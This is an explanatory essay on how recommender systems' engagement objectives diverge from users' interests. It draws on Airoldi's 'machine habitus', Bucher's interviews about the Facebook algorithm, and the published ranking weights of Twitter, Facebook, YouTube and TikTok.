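# How Recommender Systems' Goals Differ from What Their Users Want, in Music, Social Feeds and Advertising

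## What is a socialised recommender system, and what does it mean for one to be misaligned with its user?

A recommender system is software that predicts how a person will respond to many items and uses the predictions to choose and order what that person sees. Recommenders select what appears on the home pages of YouTube and Netflix, in the feeds of Facebook and Instagram, and in the playlists that music services make for each listener, as well as much of the advertising around them. Search engines are similar, but a search starts from a query, while a recommender mostly works from data it already has. In *Computational Authority in Platform Society*, the sociologist Massimo Airoldi (2023) cites a 2015 estimate that recommendations lead to about 80% of the hours people stream on Netflix.

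The company that runs a recommender has to choose what the software should increase. Nobody can directly measure whether a song pleased someone, so companies use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. The usual proxy is engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, plays and time spent. A system's encoded objective is the quantity that its training target, its ranking formula and the company's tests for approving changes all push upward. Misalignment is a systematic difference between that objective and the user's interests, so one bad song doesn't count. A feed is misaligned if it reliably gives users what scores well on the company's measure at the expense of what they came for.

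### From catalogue to screen

Take a listener who opens a music app with tens of millions of tracks behind it. Roughly this happens:

1. The software gathers candidates. A fast, crude search cuts the catalogue down to some hundreds of tracks: songs by artists she has played, songs that people with similar histories like, new releases.
2. A model estimates her response to each candidate. It has picked up from millions of past sessions what tends to follow what, and it puts out probabilities that she will play the track to the end, skip it in the first seconds or save it.
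3. The software turns these probabilities into one score per track, using weights that the company has chosen.
4. It sorts the tracks by score and applies some house rules, such as never playing the same artist twice in a row.
5. She listens, skips or closes the app, and the app records which.
6. Engineers feed the new records back into training, so that the next estimates reflect what she did this time.

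The record doesn't show why she acted as she did. A skip looks the same whether she disliked the song, had heard it too often or had a phone call coming in. The record also covers only her responses to tracks that the app offered her.

In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a recorded conversation from the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, Airoldi described how YouTube's "related videos" algorithm worked around 2015. It treated two videos as related if many people watched them in the same session. But Airoldi had also read that about 70% of YouTube views came from related videos, so the algorithm relied on viewing habits that it had largely produced itself. YouTube has since moved to more elaborate models, but any system that retrains on responses to its own output has some form of this feedback loop.

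### How a machine comes by a culture

Airoldi encountered the loop as a doctoral student in Milan. He and some friends had hoped to study musical taste by mapping which songs YouTube recommended together, but he came to think that the recommendations were shaping the behaviour they wanted to observe. *Machine Habitus* (2022), the book that grew out of this interest, treats learning algorithms as participants in social life that absorb culture from people's data and shape it in turn.

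The word *habitus* comes from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. In a review of the book, Cavalcante Silva quotes a definition of it as "systems of durable, transposable dispositions". These are ways of judging and acting that people absorb from their surroundings and then apply everywhere, mostly without thinking. For example, a child of two violinists grows up hearing at once when a note is flat, and may also grow up believing that certain kinds of music are beneath the family.

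Airoldi argues that a machine-learning system acquires something comparable, without any awareness, through a process he calls machine socialisation. As Rödl explains in a review of the book for *Science & Technology Studies*, designers first program the system for a specific purpose, which plays the part of genes. Training on a broad body of data then corresponds to a child's upbringing and gives the system a general sense of what is relevant. Finally, one person's data adapt the system to that person, much as work and friends continue to shape an adult. In the music app, designers might decide that the model should predict finished plays. The model would learn from the broad data that people who like one singer tend to like another, and from the listener's own history that she skips anything with a saxophone.

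Most of the people who do this teaching don't know they are doing it. In a Spanish review of the book, Barbeta Viñas (2023) highlights Airoldi's term "trainers" for these users, consumers and workers, who supply a system with examples simply by using their devices.

*Machine Habitus* opens with an art project from Rome that illustrates the idea. Salvatore Iaconesi and Oriana Persico led the project, which took a simple chatbot, on a tablet in a stroller, around the streets of Torpignattara, a disadvantaged and multicultural neighbourhood. The chatbot learned to converse from the residents, with no earlier training on a large general collection such as Google News or Twitter, so it would have turned out differently in a rich district. Airoldi told the ARC Centre that it picked up the social character of the neighbourhood as it learned.

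Airoldi calls the result "machine habitus", meaning "the set of cultural dispositions and propensities encoded in a machine learning system", which the system gets from data. Cavalcante Silva quotes the book's remark that "there is nothing personal in automated music recommendation", because taste is a product of shared social conditions. A weekly playlist can feel intimate and still be based on the habits of thousands of people who resemble the listener. Romele and Rodighiero, in *Digital Habitus or Personalization without Personality*, present a similar idea and call learning algorithms "habitus machines".

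The analogy has weaknesses. Cavalcante Silva objects that Bourdieu's habitus seems hardly to change over a lifetime, which makes it an odd model for software that engineers may retrain every night. Airoldi conceded much of this when Rannisto and Tikka raised the charge of determinism in *Konehabitus nyt! Bourdieulainen tutkimus algoritmien yhteiskunnassa* (2023). He said that Bourdieu's view of habitus as fixed early in life is probably too rigid, and that a machine's habitus can change too. In his 2023 chapter, he also warned that talk of autonomous, cultured machines can slide into "a soft anthropomorphism" and obscure who is accountable. That warning matters when discussing a recommender's "goals", because the software has an objective that people at a company gave it.

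### Four kinds of interaction

What happens when a socialised machine meets a person depends, for Airoldi, on two things. Cultural alignment is the degree to which the machine's learned dispositions match the user's. Informational asymmetry is the gap between what the system holds on the user and what the user knows about the system. Crossing them gives four types:

| | Dispositions match | Dispositions clash |
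|---|---|---|
| **High informational asymmetry** | Reinforcement | Transformation |
| **Low informational asymmetry** | Co-production | Disillusionment |

Reinforcement is a loop in which a recommender reproduces existing patterns. In Airoldi's example, someone watches kitten videos, the platform recommends more of them, and the person watches those as well. The viewer may not notice this happening.

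Transformation could happen to a jazz listener who leaves the app running when an album ends. The app then plays the soft piano music that most people leave on at that hour. She doesn't change it, and by spring she listens mostly to soft piano. The system has nudged her away from her own taste, and she can't explain how it happened.

In co-production, the user knows roughly how the system works and helps shape it. INFORMS (2019), a professional society for operations research and analytics, describes people who guard their profile on a shared account because they like how they have trained it. When a guest uses the account, the same article says, the owner often notices the effect at the next login. An owner who finds the home page full of the guest's cartoons, and knows why, experiences a mild form of disillusionment. Airoldi points to more serious cases, including Facebook users who told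 the media scholar Taina Bucher in interviews that the site's recommendations were "out of sync" with their interests. He argues that such users may start to doubt the machine's authority altogether.

The scheme is useful, but its asymmetry dimension combines two conditions that can occur separately. Rödl describes asymmetry as low when the user is highly aware of the algorithm or when the algorithm has little information about the user. Asymmetry is therefore low both for a new subscriber, who may understand nothing about recommenders, and for an engineer who understands them well and has ten years of listening history. If both get poor recommendations, the new subscriber only has to keep listening, while the engineer's problem probably has a cause other than too little data.

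People also move between the types. By spring the jazz listener's habits match the app's predictions, so she now belongs under reinforcement. Measuring cultural alignment at that point would show a high level, but it wouldn't show that the app had reached it by changing her habits.

### Wrong about taste, or right about taste and after something else

Cultural alignment concerns a user's taste, and leaves open what a company does with accurate knowledge of it. Barbeta Viñas makes a related complaint about Airoldi's book. He recognises that the problem lies in the technology's uses and goals, she argues, but says little about them, largely because he keeps to a sociology that avoids value judgements. This is a little harsh. In a passage that Rödl quotes from the final chapter, Airoldi traces the power of algorithms partly to "platform owners' and machine creators' arbitrary goals and interested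 assumptions", and informational asymmetry includes a user's ignorance of those goals. Still, the typology has no axis for the goal. A recommender with perfect knowledge of someone's taste is classed as reinforcement or co-production whether the company uses that knowledge to please the person or to keep her from leaving.

A recommender system can fail its user in two ways. The first is to get the user's taste wrong. For example, after a father lends his phone to his daughter, his music app plays him nursery rhymes for weeks. The company gains nothing from this mistake and would be glad to correct it. The second is to predict the user's behaviour correctly but recommend something that is bad for them. For example, a student will watch one more football clip whenever an app offers one, even at one in the morning before an exam. The app predicts this and offers the clip because its objective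 is minutes watched.

If the system's predictions became perfect, the father's problem would disappear, but the student's would get worse because the app would find the most irresistible clip every time. Better data and a "not interested" button are sensible remedies for the father's kind of failure. For the student's kind, they may do nothing, or help the system pursue the wrong objective more efficiently.

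In practice the two failures are hard to tell apart. Both look like a bad recommendation to the user, and when a system learns taste from clicks, its objective has already shaped what it learns. If thousands of people open a lurid headline and regret it a minute later, the click data show only that the headline was popular. Airoldi distinguishes the sources of the two failures, saying that developers decide the goal while the finished model emerges from data. He also claims that recommenders do more than anticipate needs and "end up manufacturing them" in profitable directions. That chapter surveys social theory and does not measure how often or how strongly this happens.

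### Three meanings of a user's interests

Whether the student's app has failed her depends on what her interests are, and people use the word "interests" in at least three ways.

What she wants can mean what she does, which economists call revealed preference. By this standard she wanted the football clips, because she watched them. It can also mean what she says she wants when asked, her stated preference. Or it can mean what is good for her. The nearest workable version of that is her reflective preference, which is what she would want if she had the facts and time to think. Even this is only an approximation, because a person can consider a bad habit carefully and decide to keep it.

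If people's choices fully reveal their preferences, the second kind of failure almost disappears. A system that maximises viewing gives people what they choose to watch, so it can fail only by predicting their choices wrongly. The claim that a recommender can predict someone's behaviour correctly and still work against her has to rest on something other than her behaviour.

Vendrov and Nixon, in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019), did appeal to something else. They posted the essay on a forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where effort and money do the most good. They argued that the best-known recommenders maximise things like clicks, time spent and daily active users, which are "only weakly correlated with what users care about". An aligned recommender, on their account, would give more weight to what people would want with more information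 and more time to deliberate. One of their suggestions was a monthly summary of how a person's time had divided among politics, sports, entertainment and education. The person would then set an ideal division, and the system would steer towards it. (Much of their case for the work rested on its likely usefulness for aligning more advanced AI.)

They also tried to estimate the size of the problem. Adding up time on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, they arrived at about 2.4 billion hours a day, or 100 million years of human time every year. If aligned recommenders made that time 1% better, the gain would be a million years of healthy life annually. The hours have some basis in company figures, but the 1% is a guess that they call conservative, and Vendrov expressed very low confidence that the numbers meant anything. The 1% also refers to wellbeing as people experience it in the moment, whereas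 they define alignment by what people would want on reflection. Someone might, on reflection, want to spend an hour on a demanding documentary but not enjoy it much at the time. In 2021 they added a note accepting a reader's point that the evidence for concrete harms from recommenders was "quite weak and speculative", though they held that their main argument did not depend on it.

An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender replied in the comments that the essay's question, why recommenders aren't aligned already, had no clear meaning because it was unclear how anyone would measure alignment with a user's interests. The engineer argued that people would surely prefer the recommendations they get from Netflix and YouTube to titles picked at random, so in a basic sense both systems were already aligned. Without a finer measure, the engineer added, nobody could tell whether a change was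 progress.

It is fair to ask for a measure, but beating a list of random titles shows only that the predictions contain real information about taste. The student's football clips would pass that test easily. Another commenter, who had been trying to switch off YouTube's recommendations because they took up too much time, proposed a different minimum: people should be better off with the recommender than without it. The commenter doubted that YouTube always met it.

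The engineer's other points were stronger. People say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch reality crime shows. Few rate anything, and even fewer will make the effort to adjust settings in an app they use for a small part of their day. If Netflix followed what people said they wanted and more of them cancelled, should we conclude that they truly preferred to live without it?

A viewer might watch crime shows most nights, tell a survey that she would like documentaries, and on reflection prefer to be asleep by eleven. Whether a home page full of crime shows is aligned with her depends on how her interests are defined. The page is well aligned if they are judged by what she does, but misaligned if they are judged by her survey answer, which calls for documentaries instead. If they are judged by what she wants on reflection, neither kind of show is much good to her after eleven,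 and the best thing the software could do is stop recommending things to watch.

The engineer's own answer was that Netflix had a financial reason to maximise subscriptions rather than viewing, so if people pay for what they want, the company's incentives ought to match their wants. This argument has some merit, because paying a bill is a slower decision than clicking on the next episode, and probably closer to what a person would endorse on reflection. But a household pays for the whole catalogue, and it can keep paying while disliking how the home page affects its evenings. The argument also does not apply to free services funded by advertising. It has become weaker for Netflix too, because since November 2022 the company has also sold a plan with advertisements, which bring in more money the longer people watch.

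Designing a recommender to act on what is good for people raises a further problem, because somebody has to decide what that is. Vendrov and Nixon recognised this problem in one of their own proposals, a recommender that filters out text likely to make its reader angry. They noted that such a filter could also suppress justified anger, such as anger at the failure to plan for Hurricane Katrina. A company with the ability to reduce its users' anger could also use it to make them angrier.

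Misalignment can still be measured. Researchers can't observe a reflective preference directly, but they can show people two versions of a feed and ask which they would rather have, or check whether the people who use a service most are also those who wish they used it less. The choice of definition hardly matters when people's behaviour matches their considered answers. But if the two differ for large numbers of people and in a consistent direction, a company that optimises only for behaviour has chosen one meaning of its users' interests over the others, whether or not anyone there intended to.

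## What did Bucher find when she asked people about the Facebook algorithm?

In *The algorithmic imaginary*, Taina Bucher (2016) asked 25 Facebook users about times they had noticed the site's algorithm at work. The article appeared online in February 2016 and in print in 2017, and researchers who study Instagram and TikTok still build on it.

Bucher, then at the University of Copenhagen, used Twitter to find people who had already described such a moment. From October 2014 to June 2015 she searched the site every few weeks for phrases such as "Facebook algorithm", and for "algorithm" together with "weird", "creepy" or "great". She kept the tweets that seemed personal and ignored marketing. She wrote to 47 people who had recently tweeted about the algorithm, and 25 agreed to answer three or four questions by email. She asked what had led them to tweet, how they thought the algorithm worked,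 and whether knowing about it had changed how they used Facebook.

Thirteen of the 25 people lived in the United States and six in Canada, and they gave ages from 20 to 64. They included students, two journalists, a biologist and a manual labourer. Bucher used pseudonyms and slightly altered the tweets she quoted. She wrote up the answers as short scenes, modelled on Kathleen Stewart's book *Ordinary Affects*, and hardly counted anything, so readers learn what kinds of things happened to people but rarely how often. Her 2018 book *If . . . Then* returns to several of the same people and adds detail.

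### What went wrong

Bucher groups her cases mostly by how an encounter with the algorithm felt, under headings such as "faulty prediction" and "popularity game". Sorting them by what went wrong instead shows that better predictions would have resolved some complaints and made others worse.

Kayla, a 23-year-old student in New York, saw several dating apps and several pregnancy apps in the same set of suggestions. She tweeted that Facebook seemed to think she was "pregnant, single, broke and should lose weight". She was not pregnant, but she had a good guess about the cause, since she had been looking at nursery decorations for a baby shower gift. Shannon, a 45-year-old career counsellor, blogged about Taylor Swift and soon saw ads for concert tickets. She said Facebook had classified her as a "12 year-old with an Amex card". These mistakes are like the nursery rhymes that the father's music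 app played him, and more data would probably correct them.

The rest of Kayla's list was accurate. She had posted about being broke and single, and she had cancelled her gym membership. Shannon's usual ads were for wrinkle cream and fat loss, and she found them "slightly offensive" because they were based on assumptions about her that she didn't like to think were true. Better prediction would not fix this, because ads targeted more precisely at people who are short of money or unhappy with their weight would remind them of it more reliably.

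Jessa, a journalist in her twenties, had what she called a "whoa" moment when she saw two ads for Nespresso while drinking one. On another morning, she saw an ad for air mattresses. She and her boyfriend had been sleeping on one since they moved to New York, but they wanted a real mattress, and he had been looking at mattresses on Amazon. Bucher thinks that the coffee ads probably reflected the time of day, among other things, and that the mattress ad may have been a coincidence. People see many ads and remember the one that matches what they are doing. Still, Jessa was uneasy about how much Facebook knew, and a correct guess made her more uneasy. In a later interview with DigiLabour, Bucher said that privacy often came up in her interviews although she hadn't asked about it, especially when people described results as "creepy".

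Lena grew up in rural Texas and made most of her Facebook friends in high school. By the time Bucher contacted her, she was a graduate student in New York who voted for the Democrats, and her feed was full of conservative posts. Facebook also suggested that she "poke" her ex-boyfriend. Airoldi quotes her phrase "out of sync" to illustrate disillusioned users, but Lena was describing her "own social network", and she admitted that she had added those friends herself. An out-of-date friend list is a problem of stale data, but the suggestion to poke her ex-boyfriend is harder to excuse, because she had already told Facebook what she wanted by hiding his posts.

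Lucas, a 25-year-old quality assurance engineer, saw the same five or six stories at the top of his Facebook feed for about four hours. He had more than a thousand friends, so something new had almost certainly happened in that time.

Two others objected that popular posts were crowding out more important ones. Michael, a 21-year-old musician, had just released an album. He announced it on what he thought was the best day of the week, put "wow!" and "this is amazing!" in his post, and got 35 plays and no downloads. He believed that a post sinks unless it gets likes and comments within about ten minutes. Nora, a Canadian student, worried that a preference for likes and shares pushed up viral videos like the ice bucket challenge and hid news such as the racial conflict in Ferguson, Missouri. Her complaint is about the feed's objective. If a feed rewards predicted likes, it would still put the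 Ferguson news at the bottom even if its predictions were perfect. Michael's case is weaker because he was complaining as a publisher rather than a reader. His followers may have preferred to see something else that evening, so the feed may have served them well by burying his post.

In December 2014, Facebook's "Year in Review" feature showed Eric Meyer a picture of his daughter, who had died that year, with the message that this was what his year had looked like. Bucher didn't interview Meyer, but Richard, one of her 25 interviewees, left Facebook because of the incident. Albert, who worked in advertising, said that a person would have known to leave the picture out "even though the post got tons of attention". If he was right about the mechanism, the software treated attention as a sign of a happy memory. That usually works, but people also respond in large numbers to a death. A correct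 record of behaviour led to a terrible conclusion in this case, and more records of the same kind would not have helped.

Rachel, a 24-year-old journalist, tweeted that the algorithm "wrecks friendship". She had over 700 Facebook friends, and when a former classmate liked one of her posts, she realised she had forgotten the woman was on the site. She admitted that it could feel "almost like a relief" not to hear from everybody, but she was angry that the algorithm was "trying to make decisions on my behalf". She might have objected even if Facebook had hidden exactly the people she would have hidden herself, because a person can want to do the choosing however good the algorithm's choices are.

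None of these people describes the predicament of the student with the football clips, though Louis, a former student from the Philippines, comes closest. He compared the algorithm to a lotus flower that makes people want more but "traps you from really getting what you want".

### The algorithmic imaginary

Nearly everyone Bucher heard from said they didn't know how the algorithm worked, then offered a theory. Michael had "no clue what the actual algorithm is", but he still had his ten-minute rule. Bucher calls this mixture the algorithmic imaginary, which she defines as the ways people think about what algorithms are, what they should be and how they function, together with what this thinking makes possible. She doesn't mean that the beliefs are false. People's ideas of what algorithms should be matter too, because people often discovered what they expected of Facebook only when it disappointed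 them.

Other researchers use the term "folk theories" for the informal explanations people build for technology they can't inspect. *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, for example, reports ten such theories among 40 Facebook users. In *Algorithmic imaginaries*, Schellewald, Firth and Lin (2026) compare Bucher's concept with related ones such as folk theories, and argue that its emphasis on emotion sets it apart. That seems right, since Michael's frustration is tied to his rule, by which he concludes at minute eleven that he has failed.

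Most of the participants had experimented with the system in some way. Their tactics had quite different aims:

| Who | What they did | What they hoped for |
|---|---|---|
| Rachel | Clicked "consciously" every day | A say in who turned up in her feed |
| Larry | Hid posts | More interesting posts |
| Jessa | Liked contradictory things | A confused algorithm |
| Lena | Posted more about the Democrats | Less Republican material |
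| Lucas | Liked and commented on posts that friends cared about | A bigger audience for those friends |
| Kate | Used several pictures and chose her words and timing | "Maximum reach" for her page for local parents |

Bucher argues that such behaviour changes the algorithm, writing that "people also do things to algorithms". What people believe about Facebook affects what they click, and Facebook's models learn from those clicks, so later rankings partly reflect those beliefs, whether or not they are correct.

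The mechanism is sound for any system that retrains on its users' behaviour, but Bucher had no way to measure how large its effect was. Jessa's contradictory likes might well scramble her own feed, but they would have a negligible effect on the general model, since Facebook had about 864 million daily users in September 2014. A belief would have to be widespread to shift that model. Bucher also told DigiLabour that it matters less whether an imaginary is true, because people who act on it make it "part of the truth". This goes too far. Nora kept other people out of her profile pictures because she thought pictures with other people in them got fewer likes. This changes the data that Facebook collects, but it doesn't make her theory correct.

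These tactics make likes misleading as evidence of what users want, a consequence that Bucher doesn't develop. Revealed preference assumes that people want what they pick, but Lucas's likes expressed loyalty to his friends, and Jessa's were deliberate nonsense. A system that treats either as evidence of taste will get that user's taste wrong, and the error arises because users have realised that their activity is being tracked.

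Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, found the same habit among 34 users of feeds such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Engineers distinguish explicit feedback, such as pressing "Not interested", from implicit feedback, which they infer from ordinary viewing and clicking. Li and colleagues add "intentional implicit feedback" for ordinary-looking behaviour that people use as a signal. Their opening example is a design student who grows tired of repetitive recommendations and quickly skips videos that she normally enjoys. Her skips look like dislike in the data, but she only wants a break from those videos. Interviewees used such signals particularly to get more variety or more relevant posts.

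In *The Hyperdodge*, Witzenberger (2018) drew on ten interviews to argue that researchers should focus less on algorithms' objectives and more on how users resist algorithms. Studying both seems necessary, since a person can dodge an algorithm successfully only if she has some idea of its objective.

### How unusual were these people?

People who tweet about an algorithm know that it exists, but many Facebook users in 2015 did not. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, recruited 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, using quotas for gender, age, ethnicity and income to roughly match the US population. The researchers asked each participant to imagine that a friend named Sarah had posted something visible to all her friends, and whether the post would appear in the participant's own feed. Twenty-five of the 40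 (62.5%) thought that it would, and didn't know that Facebook filtered the feed.

The 15 who did know were heavy users, visiting Facebook about 27 times a day on average, compared with seven for the others. All of them posted as well as read, and they included all seven people who managed a Facebook page or group. Bucher's participants seem similar. Kate ran a page, and Michael and Nora followed their likes minute by minute. Bucher also collected tweets at a time when Facebook's algorithms were in the news, after the company had experimented with the emotional tone of people's feeds.

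Another survey from 2015 points the other way. Bucher reports that Emilee Rader and Rebecca Gray asked 464 people whether they thought Facebook showed them everything their friends posted. Three quarters said no and only 8% said yes. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because asking whether a feed shows everything hints that it might not, while the question about Sarah gives little hint of this. People can also know that posts go missing without knowing why. Pew Research Center's *Many Facebook users don't understand how the site's news feed works* found that around half of US adult users couldn't explain why some posts appeared and others didn't. Awareness doesn't always lead to complaint, either. In *To be or not to be algorithm aware*, Gran, Booth and Bucher sorted Norwegians into six groups, some of them affirmative or neutral and others sceptical or critical.

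So Bucher's sample overrepresents people who were both aware of the algorithm and annoyed by it, and it can't be used to estimate how many users felt as Lena did. Eslami and colleagues could test whether ordinary users, once aware, would start to behave like Rachel or Lucas, because they went on to show their participants what Facebook had left out. An application called FeedVis displayed all the stories a person's friends had posted next to the ones that had reached the feed.

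Many participants were shocked, and one compared the experience to "waking up in 'the Matrix'". Seven had assumed that the friends missing from their feeds didn't post, and others had taken a friend's absence as a sign that they weren't close. These users had suffered a small harm for years and blamed their friends rather than the algorithm. Bucher's method could never have found them, because they didn't know about the algorithm and so wouldn't have tweeted about it.

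The researchers then let people correct the feed. Participants first looked at friends whose posts Facebook had shown nearly always, about half the time or almost never, and they moved 43% of those friends to a different category. Next they looked at ten stories that had reached the feed and ten that hadn't, chosen at random, and moved 17% on average. Both results are stated preferences from the same people in the same session, so how wrong the feed appears depends on whether people are judging friends or stories. A woman may want her brother at the top of her feed, for example, but not care for much of what he posts.

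By the end, 21 of the 40 had come to appreciate the filtering, often after seeing how many of the hidden stories were likes, comments and birthday greetings between their friends. Of the 30 who replied to a follow-up two to six months later, 24 were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and six were less satisfied. One woman had stopped using Facebook because she felt that it had lied to her. Twenty-one of the 30 said that they now tried to steer what they saw, either through the settings or by changing whose posts they liked. These are self-reports from people who had spent up to three hours in a laboratory thinking about the subject, and a quarter of the original group did not reply. Even so, people who know about the filtering seem to click more deliberately, and Bucher's participants were probably early to do this rather than unusual.

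### Annoyance as evidence

Bucher names the small sample and the single platform as limits of her study. A larger problem for studying misalignment is that we can't infer an algorithm's objective from how users feel about it. Michael suspected that Facebook showed only posts that people had paid to promote. Anthony, a 64-year-old art professor, suspected deliberate experiments. Neither could check, and a careless default can irritate a user just as much as a profitable policy. "The algorithm" in these stories also covers the feed, the ads, the app suggestions and the Year in Review, which were separate pieces of software and need not have shared a goal. The Finnish researcher Minna Ruckenstein told the Kone Foundation that what people react to in such stories exists "in the cultural imagination" and no longer matches what the technology does.

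This hardly refutes Bucher, who set out to study experience and argued that people can experience an algorithm without access to its code. A single case is also enough to support some of her points. Kayla's shows that an inference can be correct and still unwelcome, and Lucas's shows that clicking "like" on a post doesn't always mean liking it.

How well does irritation track misalignment? Smith, Jayne and Burke (2022), in *Recommender Systems and Algorithmic Hate*, reviewed published cases of users turning against recommenders, using "hate" for anything from mild irritation upwards. They name four causes:

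- Users don't understand the system.
- The system harms them, for instance by suppressing what they post.
- Its objective differs from theirs.
- They feel that they have no control.

Only one of the four is misalignment in the strict sense, so an annoyed user may be misunderstanding a system whose goals match hers. Smith and colleagues also point out that people don't dislike a system for a harm they haven't noticed. They cite TikTok users who felt so well understood that they described themselves as addicted. The student with the football clips might also rate her app highly despite a harm she hasn't noticed.

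Bucher's later interviews suggest that people react mainly to how much control they feel they have. *Affective Landscapes*, the chapter of her book that extends the 2016 article, draws on 35 interviews. Ten of these were longer conversations in spring 2016 with social media users in their early twenties. Ryan, who was 21, said that on Facebook "the algorithm is controlling me", whereas Netflix, his favourite, helped him find things based on what he had watched. Melissa, a Canadian student, thought Netflix gave her the "greatest control" because it used her own behaviour and not her friends'. Nora trusted Google more than Facebook, partly because people come to a search engine already knowing what they are looking for.

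None of them knew what Netflix was trying to increase. Their trust came from feeling that they had set the terms themselves, and a company can create that feeling without changing its objective.

A story about Amazon in the same chapter shows how hard it is to infer the motive behind a bad recommendation. Robin, a transgender woman at the start of her transition, bought makeup and got suggestions for power tools, which she had never ordered. She thought that anyone reading her purchase history would guess that she was transgender, and she suspected that Amazon avoided the guess because offending customers by mistake would cost more than the extra sales were worth. If she was right, the recommendation was a business decision rather than an error about her taste, but she had no way to find out.

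Bucher turned to documents for evidence about Facebook's objectives. The introduction to her book quotes a Facebook patent application which states that "better-connected users tend to increase their use" of a social network, creating more opportunities for advertising. The application describes scoring a friendship by how much it might increase a user's activity, and using the score to help decide whether to show an ad. Another application proposes suggesting less active members as friends, because gaining friends would probably make them more active. Companies apply for patents on many things they never build, so the documents don't prove that Facebook ranked Rachel's friends this way. But they show that its engineers had considered using friendships to raise engagement, which the accounts of 25 unhappy users could not have shown.

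### Newer feeds

In 2015, Facebook mostly ranked posts from people a user had chosen to connect with. TikTok and much of Instagram now also show posts from strangers and respond quickly to small signals, which gives users more to theorise about. But users are no better able to check their theories, because the algorithms are mostly private, as *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) notes of TikTok and similar services. Users also still complain about the official remedies. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) cites reports from TikTok users that the "Not Interested" button is ineffective.

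Some people defend social media algorithms, though Bucher's method was unlikely to find many of them. Low, Ehret and Hagh (2025), in *Algorithmic imaginings and critical digital literacy on #BookTok*, analysed 57 videos about the algorithm from TikTok's community of readers. They identified five kinds of "imagining": defending the algorithm, criticising it, explaining it, exploring it and advising others on how to work it.

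Song, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mess Up My Algorithm*, study the algorithmic imaginary in private messages. They interviewed 21 young adults in Korea who exchanged memes with friends on Instagram. Many believed that opening, finishing or liking a meme from a friend changed what Instagram recommended next. Sometimes the change pleased them. One woman who had become interested in cows and goats was happy to see far more goats after a friend began sending them. When a friend sent things they disliked, participants described the spread of similar posts as contamination. Song and colleagues call this spread "algorithmic contagion".

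Bucher's participants mostly saw themselves as dealing with Facebook alone. In the Korean study a friend is involved, which makes the problem harder to escape. One woman who kept receiving memes she didn't want asked how she was supposed to block someone who was still her friend. Eighteen of the 21 participants did no more than press "Not Interested" on particular posts or scroll past them. People open what a friend sends them partly out of courtesy, so if the software does learn from these exchanges, it may be counting courtesy as a sign of what they like.

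Whether Instagram learns from them is unknown. Song and colleagues studied beliefs and did not test Instagram. Their screening survey also asked applicants whether they thought memes in messages affected their feeds. That question may have given some of them the idea and helped select others who already believed it.

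## What are recommenders built to maximise?

Bucher's interviewees had to guess what Facebook designed its software to increase. Outsiders now know somewhat more, because companies have published parts of some ranking systems and journalists have obtained internal documents about others. Most of the big feeds score posts much as the music app scores tracks, by combining several predictions in one formula.

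A company encodes an objective in three places. Engineers first choose which behaviour the model will learn to predict, then write the formula. Once the formula is running, the company decides which measures a change must improve before it reaches all users. Engineers normally test a change by giving it to a random sample of users for a week or two and comparing them with everyone else.

The measure a company uses to decide which changes to launch gets little public attention, but it can override the other choices. Suppose a team adds a prediction of survey answers to the formula, and people with the new feed rate it higher but spend 1% less time on it. If the company launches only changes that increase time spent, it will keep the old feed. Over a few hundred such tests, the feed will drift towards maximising time spent, even if time spent appears nowhere in the code.

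### One score from many predictions

The usual formula is:

score = sum over actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

Twitter published its weights in 2023, shortly before it became X. According to *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a web page that explains them, the model predicted 15 kinds of engagement, and a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5. (An early reading, CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, put a reply at 27. Twitter revised the file once after releasing it, as Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes, which probably explains the difference.)

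Take two posts, and ignore every action except likes and replies:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 10% | 1% | 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.01 | 0.185 |
| Complaint about parking | 4% | 3% | 0.5 × 0.04 + 13.5 × 0.03 | 0.425 |

The complaint ranks higher than the photo, although fewer than half as many people will like it. Replies supply about 95% of its score, and a reply that insults the author counts as much as one that agrees. The order of these two posts depends only on how much a reply counts relative to a like. The photo would rank higher if a reply counted for less than three likes, but Twitter had set the value at 27 likes.

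### How the formulas developed

YouTube at first recommended videos that people were likely to click on. This favoured misleading titles, since a viewer who gave up after five seconds counted as much as one who stayed to the end. In 2012 the company switched to maximising watch time. Cristos Goodrow, who ran its recommendations, wrote on the company's blog in 2021 that views immediately fell by 20%, a loss YouTube accepted because it thought watch time was a better measure of what viewers valued.

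Covington, Adams and Sargin, three Google engineers, described the resulting system in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016). Their ranking model predicted how many minutes of viewing would follow each time YouTube showed someone a video. They relied on live tests for the final decision on any change. The results of these tests did not always agree with results from stored data.

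Watch time deals with the viewer who clicks and leaves. It does nothing for the student with the football clips, who stays.

In January 2018 Facebook chose a different proxy. Mark Zuckerberg announced that he was changing the goal he gave his product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions". He expected people to spend less time on Facebook. The change applied to the measure teams would use to judge their work as well as to the ranking formula. *The Wall Street Journal* made the formula public in 2021, when it reported on internal documents. A like earned one point, a reshare without added text earned five and a substantial comment earned 30, which made a substantial comment worth about as many likes as a reply was at Twitter.

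In December 2021, *The New York Times* described TikTok's formula, based on an internal document called "TikTok Algo 101". In simplified form, the formula multiplied each of four predictions by its own value and added up the results. The predictions were the chances of a like, a comment and a play, and the expected playing time. According to the document, the goal was to gain daily active users, and the two measures that served it were how many people came back and how long they stayed.

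### What the feeds rank by now

X publishes the most detail. It released code for its "For You" feed in January 2026, but without the weights. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported that outside experts found little in the code to help them understand the feed. By May, X was describing the predictor as a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, based on its language model Grok. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale found the hand-tuned sum still in the code, with 22 weighted actions, after assuming that the new model had replaced it.

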